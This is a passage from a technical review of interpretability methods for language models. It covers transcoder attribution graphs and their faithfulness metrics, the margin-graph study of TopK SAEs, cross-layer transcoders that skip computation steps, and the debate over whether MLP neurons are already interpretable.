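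Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Replacement is the share of the total influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens.

A three-step chain shows how completeness and replacement differ. The tokens feed one feature, which feeds a second, which feeds the output. The two features and the output each get 80% of their input from the previous step and 20% from an error node. Completeness is therefore 0.8, but replacement is only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$, because some influence is lost to errors at every step.

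On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the graph from a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The graph from per-layer transcoders, each of which reproduces only its own layer's MLP, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs are almost equally complete at each step, so the difference in replacement probably comes from path length. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If those lengths applied here, raising each completeness score to the power of its path length would give about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores.

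A transcoder can get a higher replacement score by shortening the paths, even if the original model takes the longer route. The score measures how little the graph relies on error nodes, so a graph could score a perfect 1 while describing the wrong mechanism. Using the absolute values of edge weights also distorts the score, because two strong edges that cancel each other still count as influence.

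Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later jointly replicated and extended the method. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters. Training transcoders to match the model's final output brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but did not improve the replacement score. Adding a linear connection that bypasses the sparse features reduced reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score either. Improving predictions, reconstruction or graph quality therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement in the other two.

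They also found that the sparsest transcoders did not give the best small graphs. For a given final size, it was better to train with about five to ten times as many active features as the graph should contain, then prune the excess. A poor graph may therefore result from a bad balance between the sparsity imposed in training and the amount of pruning afterwards.

### Checking the graph against the model

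Researchers test whether the model works as a graph suggests by changing a feature in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's edges. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the model.

This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the researchers froze attention patterns in the model as well, which makes the direct effect of one feature on the next almost certain to agree with the graph. They point out that only the indirect effects are informative. If a graph has a path from A to B to C, inhibiting A will reduce B almost automatically, so the informative result is whether C changes too.

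A broader test applied the same disturbance to the original model and to the corrected replacement model behind the graph, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancy grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstruct better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful. The effects differed more in size than in direction, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are responsible. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, but that predictions many layers downstream are much less reliable.

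### Features that enter and leave

Such discrepancies can arise when an intervention changes which features are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often this happens between SAEs at neighbouring layers of Pythia models. In these TopK SAEs, a feature's margin is how far its encoder score would have to move to change which features are active.

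Take three features A, B and C in the later layer, of which the SAE keeps two. An intervention on the earlier layer lowers B's score by 0.3 and leaves the other scores as they were (all figures invented):

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activity before | Activity after | Standard graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |

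The standard graph predicts the new scores correctly but keeps the old selection, so it predicts that B falls slightly when B actually drops out and C replaces it. The prediction error is 95% as large as the true change in activity. Li's alternative, the margin graph, uses the same predicted scores to make a new selection of the top two, which gives the right answer.

Across five public pairs of SAEs, setting one active feature to zero changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted on average for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activity. Reducing a feature by 10% changed the selection in only 19% to 25% of cases.

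For one pair on Pythia-70M, selecting the active features again cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li proves that the margin graph is exact if the model's own layer responds linearly to the intervention, so the graph's remaining error comes from the layer's curvature. Unlike the other graph, the margin graph also keeps the predicted scores of inactive features. To separate the effects of these two changes, Li tested a version that kept all the scores but compared them with the old cutoff. Over three strengths of intervention, this version's error was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph, so selecting again accounted for most of the improvement.

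Both graphs use the same model, SAEs and predicted scores, so the improvement cannot come from better features. Most of the standard graph's error in this test came from the graph itself. A researcher who saw only that the traced features failed to predict the intervention's effect might have blamed the SAE's dictionary or concluded that the model's features don't interact in an orderly way.

The problem depends heavily on the type of SAE. On a pair of ReLU SAEs, which don't limit the number of active features, the standard graph's error was only 0.075, and selecting again reduced it to 0.022. When a ReLU feature becomes active, its activation rises from zero, whereas a TopK feature's activation jumps to about the cutoff. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, so features can also jump but don't compete for a fixed number of places. Li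 did not measure any JumpReLU SAEs, so the 74% to 89% may not apply to Anthropic's graphs.

For 48 interventions at one position, the margin graph took 3.5 times as long on an A100 processor as rerunning the layer for each one. It also loses its advantage over the standard graph when many features change together. When Li removed all 16 active features at once on the Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631.

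### Better coefficients and worse predictions

Li then tested whether the more accurate feature activities also predict the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, using the same Pythia-70M pair. After each of 4,893 interventions, Li inserted the predicted activities into the model and measured how well this reproduced the change in its preference for the correct verb form.

| Prediction | Error in feature activity (median) | Error in verb preference (mean) |
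|---|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.739 | 0.146 |
| Margin graph | 0.121 | 0.285 |
| No change | 1 | 0.237 |

The first column comes from ordinary text and the second from the agreement task, in units of the model's raw output scores. The margin graph did worse on verb preference than predicting no change.

The three-feature example shows why. If B and C have perpendicular directions of length one, replacing B with C moves the reconstruction by about 4.2, even if the activation moved by only a few tenths. In the real model, the reconstruction error must therefore change by almost as much in the opposite direction. Li's test inserted the new activities but kept the old error, so nothing cancelled the jump in the reconstruction. On the five TopK pairs, entering and leaving features typically changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation changed. On the ReLU pair,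 the ratio was 0.045.

Since the margin graph's activities are close to those the SAE produces, the exact activities would presumably fail in much the same way. This part of the failure comes from the SAE and the test's fixed error. The SAE's code jumps when the model's activation hardly moves, so a graph can describe the SAE more accurately without describing the model more accurately. The standard graph does better on the output partly because it leaves out these jumps.

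The same mechanism could make errors compound over several layers. Li predicted the features two layers downstream by first reconstructing the layer in between from its predicted features. This gave errors of 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. Passing the change through both layers of the original model, without an SAE in between, reduced the error to 0.053. Circuit tracing uses transcoders instead of SAEs, but it also holds errors fixed between layers, so a similar effect may contribute to the growing discrepancies that Ameisen and colleagues found.

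The cutoff also affects comparisons between SAEs trained with different random seeds. Li rewrote the graph of one SAE pair in terms of another's features, letting each feature correspond to a combination of several. This reproduced 85% of the first graph's squared size when the second graph included all its features, but 47% when it included only the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop. Two graphs with similar underlying connections can therefore look quite different because related features fell on opposite sides of a cutoff.

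### When a cross-layer transcoder skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder can also reproduce every MLP correctly and still have the wrong steps. Consider a small network with four inputs, each 1 or −1, that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

Its first layer detects whether the members of each pair differ, with the four neurons $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, $\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$, $\text{ReLU}(c-d-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$. Its second layer adds up their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so the result is 1 only if both pairs differ. But features that read the inputs directly can produce the same result in one step. With $u = a - b$ and $v = c - d$, it equals

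$$\text{ReLU}(u+v-3) + \text{ReLU}(u-v-3) + \text{ReLU}(v-u-3) + \text{ReLU}(-u-v-3)$$

In a cross-layer transcoder, a first-layer feature can supply the second layer's output. Researchers built a two-layer network by hand and trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 of its possible inputs. The network outputs 1 for four of those inputs, so its result can be written as four terms, each a lookup for one input. The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature, whereas per-layer transcoders kept the second step. A graph from the cross-layer transcoder would connect the inputs directly to the result and omit the real intermediate step.

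The sparsity penalty encourages this. When both pairs differ, the network itself uses two active neurons in the first layer and one in the second. A transcoder with one lookup feature for each input needs only one active feature for both layers. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty does account for how much a feature writes, but it measures this by the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a combined length of 3, while nine separate features, each writing one of those vectors, would have a total of 9. The penalty also flattens out for large values. Extending an existing feature to more layers therefore adds less to the penalty than using new features.

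The original network and the lookup formula give the same outputs on the training inputs, so comparing those outputs can't distinguish them. They differ when $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, where the original network returns 1 and the lookup formula returns 0. An intervention also distinguishes them. If the first layer's output no longer reaches the second, the original network always returns 0, but the lookup formula still works.

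There is some evidence of the same tendency in language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In cross-layer graphs of Gemma-2-2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all the positive contributions to the output, while in per-layer graphs these contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

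The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma completes a passage from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. But the model may retrieve the memorised text in one step, in which case the cross-layer graph is closer to the truth. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the disagreement between the methods does not show which is wrong.

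Many of the steps that cross-layer transcoders remove may be repetitions. Models often amplify the same information over several layers, and Ameisen and colleagues designed the method to represent such a chain with one feature. When their test model named Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, the per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in layer 1. But they also found Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other across layers, and the cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. They say that if the interaction occurs in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to that model.

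Another reply is that a shortcut is harmless if it also predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. That may be enough for someone who wants only predictions, but it doesn't show whether the model worked out an intermediate result. Penalising the output vectors for each layer separately would stop the penalty from favouring long features. In one informal trial on Qwen 3 models, such a penalty did little to change how the active features were distributed over the layers.

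### A circuit that researchers already knew

A stronger test is to trace a circuit that researchers have already worked out by other methods. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be larger than 11. Hanna and colleagues had already found MLP neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, with effects that change with the starting year.

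Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features. The replacement model built from it reached 59% token accuracy with an average of 79 active features. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the most influential features, and measured how much each promoted every possible answer as they varied the starting year.

They found many features that were clearly relevant, without the lengthy experiments behind the original discovery. Yet the features divided the task differently from the neurons. One of the most influential promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for 11. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help find a later year.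 In ordinary text, it was active before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons".

The narrow features could be an artefact of sparsity, like the features that tile a circle in small pieces. Lindsey and colleagues consider this likely. They report a similar result for addition. Other work has found that models represent numbers along a helix, but attribution graphs contain separate features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues say transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures.

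Goodfire notes that the choice of prompt may also explain why some features work only near 11, since the researchers chose the features from a single prompt that starts with 11. Hanna and colleagues had combined results from many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace, which records how the model handled one input, not its general method. To distinguish the two explanations, one could select features using prompts that cover all starting years and add up their effects. If the sum has the same pattern as the neurons' effects, the transcoder has kept the mechanism but split it across features. If it doesn't, either the transcoder gets similar answers in a different way, or the effects depend on interactions that the sum ignores.

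The known circuit isn't a perfect standard either, since researchers have only partly worked it out. Some of the unexpected features may reflect things GPT-2 does that the earlier analysis missed.

### Can matching outputs rule out a bad decomposition?

Studies that use circuit tracing often need to show that a circuit is missing from the model and not just from the transcoders. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which studies AI agents that store facts about their users. They divided the agent's work into three stages: writing facts to memory, managing them (deciding whether to add, update, delete or leave an entry), and reading them to answer a question.

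For each stage, they traced circuits in four Qwen-3 models with per-layer transcoders and removed the ten features that recurred most often. They measured how much the probability of the model's chosen token fell, and compared this with the drop from removing ten random features in the same layers. The table gives the difference between the two drops.

| Model | Writing | Managing | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
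| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the smallest model, the effects for writing and reading were too small to distinguish from zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can decide what to do with a memory before they can reliably extract or use its content. The smallest model's transcoders were a sparser type than the 4B and 8B models used, so they checked whether this could explain the result. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 98.7% of prompts, which they say rules out decomposition quality as the explanation.

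The 98.7% figure can't support that conclusion. It is an average over 50 prompts for each stage, or about 148 matches out of 150. The study describes a replacement model that includes an error term for each input, but doesn't specify whether the matching test included these terms. If it did, the replacement should match the original by construction, however poor the transcoders are. The models and prompts differ too much for a direct comparison, but 98.7% is far above the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues report and the 59% that Goodfire reports for replacement models without error terms.

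Even if the test left out the error terms, high agreement would show only that the replacement model preserves the answer. That answer may come from a part that the circuit analysis doesn't cover, such as attention layers that copy a fact directly from the conversation. Mao and colleagues do limit their claim of no detectable signal to the MLPs. A short n-gram model might also match some of the answers, since every prompt ends partway through a fixed output format.

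The computation may also be spread over more than ten features. In the 8B model, removing 100 features instead of ten raised the effect on writing from 0.224 to 0.358, which the researchers take as a sign that larger models distribute this computation. They don't report this comparison for the smallest model, although its writing and reading features were spread across ten layers. The problem is clearest in the toy network with the two XORs, where the cross-layer transcoder matched every output but left out the intermediate step.

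Other results in the study are better evidence that the transcoders did not cause the missing circuit. The 14B model also had the sparser type of transcoder, yet its writing and reading circuits were detectable. The researchers found the same order in two Gemma-3 models with different transcoders. With a second memory system, which requires keywords instead of full sentences, even the smallest Qwen model had a detectable writing circuit, so its transcoders can capture at least some work of this kind. But this result also suggests that whether the circuit is missing depends on the form of the task and not only on the size of the model.

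A more direct check, which doesn't use the transcoders, would be to replace the outputs of whole MLPs in the smallest model with their averages, on prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model still answers correctly, the attention layers probably do most of the computation, leaving little for the transcoders to capture. If it doesn't, the MLPs matter, and the next step is to remove larger groups of features, and then the error terms, to locate the missing computation.

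## Tracing neurons instead of learned features

Circuit tracing needs error nodes because transcoders reproduce MLPs imperfectly, and a cross-layer transcoder can also skip steps that the MLPs take. Researchers can avoid both problems by tracing the MLPs' own neurons, whose contributions add up to the exact output. Many had given up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and circuits made of neurons seemed to need far too many of them.

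To test whether researchers gave up on neurons too early, one can build circuits from neurons and from a learned dictionary and compare how many units each needs to reproduce the same behaviour. If neurons need as few units, their earlier failure was at least partly a decoder limit, because only the method of reading them has changed.

### What counts as a neuron

In most recent language models, each MLP neuron takes two readings of the input $x$ and multiplies them:

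$$a_i = \phi(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

The vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$ are learned weights. The function $\phi$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The product $a_i$ is the neuron's value, and $w_i$ is the fixed direction it writes to the residual stream. The sum has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction and is exact, but it isn't sparse, because almost every neuron has a nonzero value.

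Earlier comparisons with learned features usually treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as the neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, and they all write to the same 4,096 coordinates. If a neuron's direction $w_i$ is random, the 410 coordinates with the largest entries contain only about 44% of its squared length. A circuit may therefore need hundreds of output coordinates to capture what one neuron does. The MLP also applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, but not to the output coordinates.

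### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) compares these units on Llama 3.1 8B. It uses four kinds of sentence opening, including "The secretaries near the cars", which has the same structure as "the keys to the cabinet". It pairs each opening with a version whose subject is switched between singular and plural. It searches for circuits on 300 such pairs and tests them on 40 others, measuring how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the wrong one.

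They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top $k$, and set all other units of the same kind to their average values. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where each $m$ is the preference for the correct form and $m_{\text{none}}$ is what remains when every unit has its average value. For example, if the original model prefers the correct form by 5 points, the fully averaged one by 1 and the circuit by 4.2, faithfulness is 0.8. They also ran the reverse test, in which they averaged only the circuit and checked whether the preference disappeared.

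They changed the units first and the ranking method second:

| Units | Ranking method | Size of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output coordinates | integrated gradients | about 100 times the size of neuron circuits |
| Neurons | integrated gradients | somewhat larger than with SAE features |
| Neurons | RelP | similar to SAE features, nearly perfect with about 200 neurons |

The change of units therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the better ranking method closes the remaining gap with SAEs.

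Integrated gradients moves a unit from its value in one sentence to its value in the paired sentence and averages the slope of the preference along the way. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, each requiring a backward pass through the model. RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass. It holds the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each gate at their original values, which makes the rest of the model linear. It also halves the slope wherever two numbers are multiplied. In the product 3 × 2 = 6, multiplying each factor by its slope would credit 6 to both the 3 and the 2, for a total of 12. Halving the slopes makes the credits add up to 6.

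Freezing attention in an attribution graph can hide how the model works. In this test, freezing affects only how neurons are ranked, because Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness in the original model. A bad approximation would select the wrong neurons and lower the faithfulness score. RelP barely improved circuits built from SAE features on MLP outputs and did not improve circuits built from SAE features on the residual stream, so comparisons that used integrated gradients had put neurons at a disadvantage.

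The comparison favored the SAEs in one respect, because their circuits could include an SAE's reconstruction error as a single unit, even though this error is a vector that may combine the effects of many features. But the SAEs came from two public collections, and better SAEs might need smaller circuits. The main comparison also doesn't include transcoders.

The 200 neurons don't fully explain agreement either. The circuit contains only MLP neurons and leaves the attention layers intact, so it doesn't explain how information about "secretaries" reaches "cars". The connections are also far from readable. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 10% of up to 500,000 possible edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

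A small circuit could also contain neurons that each respond to several unrelated concepts. Suppose one neuron responds to both plural subjects and chemical formulas. None of the test sentences mentions chemistry, so the neuron would appear to detect only plural subjects. Arora and colleagues showed that the model uses few neurons for this task, but those neurons may respond to other concepts in other text.

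Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Anthropic researchers had earlier studied in another model using cross-layer transcoders. The method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the ones found with transcoders. The match is weaker evidence than it appears because they already knew those groups. Also, one neuron in the "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Houston.

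Their interventions are more convincing. Changing the neurons in any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing the value of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons already give small circuits, transcoders may work well partly because some of their features match neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a feature as a neuron feature if its encoder row and dictionary direction both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. Since a neuron's value can be positive or negative, they treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

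The table gives the share of neuron features two thirds of the way through several models, first among all features in the dictionary and then among those active on ordinary text.

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Neuron features, of all | Neuron features, of active ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
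| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but make up more than half of the activity, because they are active over ten times as often as other features. They are much rarer in early layers, and sometimes almost absent. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one.

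The neuron features also seem to account for most of the transcoder's similarity to the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, which describe how each output responds to small changes in the input. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was the same with only the neuron features and about 0.05 with only the other features. A neuron feature matches part of the MLP's Jacobian almost by definition, but the other features could have matched combinations of neurons and mostly did not. The test covers only small changes, so it may miss features that matter for larger ones.

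The results of retraining with another random seed are more mixed. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in a second run, and 78% of these were neuron features. With a million features, about 22,000 reappeared, but only 48% were neuron features. The abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is too strong, because over 11,000 other features also reappeared at the largest size, and nobody has explained them.

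In TopK transcoders, the encoder rows of features that didn't match neurons stayed fairly close to their random starting values after training, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, so many of these features were partly arbitrary. The rows of features that did match neurons had moved away completely. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features moved a long way whether they matched neurons or not. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder rows at neuron directions, 92% of the features were similar to a neuron after training, compared with 11% after a random start. The transcoder reached the same loss from either start, though sooner from neuron directions, so the loss doesn't determine which of these dictionaries training finds.

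They also tried replacing transcoders with neurons. For each token, they kept only the 50 or so neurons with the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this reconstructed the MLP's output worse than always guessing the mean. After they trained a linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still considerably higher. The same happened in other models.

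A researcher comparing reconstruction error would have chosen the transcoders, even though the corrected neurons preserved the predictions better. But part of the neurons' advantage may come from the linear map, which was trained partly to match the original predictions. The transcoders had no such map, and adding one would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons themselves.

### Two-word phrases

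Transcoders detect specific phrases better than neurons do. Across the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, probes on neurons matched or beat probes on transcoder features in all eight models tested. The tasks where transcoders consistently won involved bigrams (two-word phrases), so Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the test to 1,500 phrases from web text.

The transcoders again did better, but the best neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988, which looks nearly perfect. However, the text that most activated each chosen unit contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons.

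A unit can have a high AUC without being specific to the phrase. Suppose a phrase occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and a neuron is equally active on every occurrence and on 1% of all other tokens. Its AUC is 0.995, yet it is active on about 100 other tokens for every occurrence of the phrase. Several such neurons together could identify the phrase if each responds to a different set of other tokens.

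These phrases are therefore the study's best candidates for concepts that the model spreads over several neurons and that a dictionary can separate. The colour red is a similar case. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each respond to other things too. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded to red more specifically.

But a transcoder's encoder can also construct a phrase detector that the model doesn't have, much as an SAE's encoder can compute the XOR of two bits. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents these features. One could test this by removing a phrase feature's contribution from the MLP's output and checking whether the model's predictions change after that phrase but not after other phrases that activate the same neurons.

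The result also depends on the architecture. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs and uses only a few for each token. Its neurons responded most strongly to the right phrase in 20.1% of cases. This type of model has many more neurons than a dense model, and more of them can be dedicated to narrow concepts.

### The dispute over mixed neurons

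Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons had never been as mixed as researchers believed. He had helped establish the view he now rejects. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and its audits of language models preliminary.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had cited it as a case of one neuron representing unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Almost any two objects have something in common, so an explanation like this is convincing only if it predicts the neuron's response to images that weren't used to develop the explanation.

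Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out from one concept into related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the final neuron would find two triggers that seem unrelated, although "diy" links them.

He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. In versions that varied 300-fold in size, the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one type of car. If a shortage of neurons forced models to mix unrelated concepts, the smaller versions should have mixed more of them. This is a good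 test in principle, but the result depends on what the judge accepts as a single concept. Blind ratings of the same neurons, with an untrained network as a control, would make the test much stronger.

The most widely quoted figures concern language models:

| Model and year | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | about 1.7% |
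| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |

The first figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, and Hindustan Times reports the second. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's value. A neuron that responds to ships when positive and to cooking when negative would therefore count as two clean poles in the last row, even though its two meanings are unrelated. In the same audit, about 7% of the poles had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

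Zvi Mowshowitz points out in a roundup of replies to the essay on his Substack, thezvi, that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The model, the tools and the criteria all changed. The comparison within GPT-2 XL is better because the model stayed the same, so none of the increase can come from cleaner neurons. Some of it may come from better descriptions and some from a looser criterion. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 measure could separate these two effects.

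Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also objected that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how many of a neuron's weaker responses one includes. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

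Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a judge can tell apart the texts that activate different units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest responses, but noticeably worse when it sampled from the whole range of responses.

### Do the weak responses matter?

Ignoring weak responses is reasonable if they have little effect on the model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up from November, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron values for each input raised the loss by 2.9%.

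Most of the activity therefore contributes little to the average prediction. But a small increase in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability, as it did when Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE into GPT-4. The weak values could also matter a lot in rare situations that hardly affect the average.

Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's responses by the circuits it took part in rather than by how similar the texts looked. Most neurons had only one group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

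They also tested whether written descriptions predict what neurons do. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since a description of only the general topic would often be enough. A harder test was to predict the neuron's value at every token in passages where it is strongly active, then insert these predictions into the model. This repaired 73% of what the researchers considered the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. These two results are much better evidence, because a vague description shouldn't be able to produce them.

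Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An existing description, based only on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated subjects may therefore have a simple effect that researchers missed by looking only at what activates them.

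### Superposition beyond the neuron

One argument for superposition is that single neurons appear to combine unrelated concepts at random. The new evidence weakens that argument, but it is less informative about the residual stream, where most of the SAEs discussed so far operate.

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons across its 32 layers, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so most of the directions they write to can't be perpendicular to one another. If even a tenth of these neurons represent distinct concepts, the residual stream contains more than ten times as many concepts as dimensions, and those concepts interfere with one another. Neurons that each represent a single concept would therefore be a reason to expect superposition in the residual stream. Researchers would still need an SAE or a similar method to separate the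 concepts there, unless they can trace each one back to the neurons and attention heads that wrote it.

Interpreting combinations of neurons is another open problem. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda's main worry is that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may play a different role in combination with others. For example, one neuron might respond to plural nouns and another to the first noun of a sentence, and the model could treat the subject as plural only when both are active. The descriptions of both neurons would be accurate, but neither would mention plural subjects.

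To check, the researcher can run the model on ordinary text and record how often each of the 200 neurons in the agreement circuit has its strong responses with a plural subject. She can then suppress the neurons one at a time and in pairs. If a single neuron responds mainly to plural subjects, and suppressing it shifts the model from "are" to "is", she has found the feature that her SAE lacked. If only pairs or larger groups have this effect, she is looking for a combination of neurons and again needs a method for finding it.
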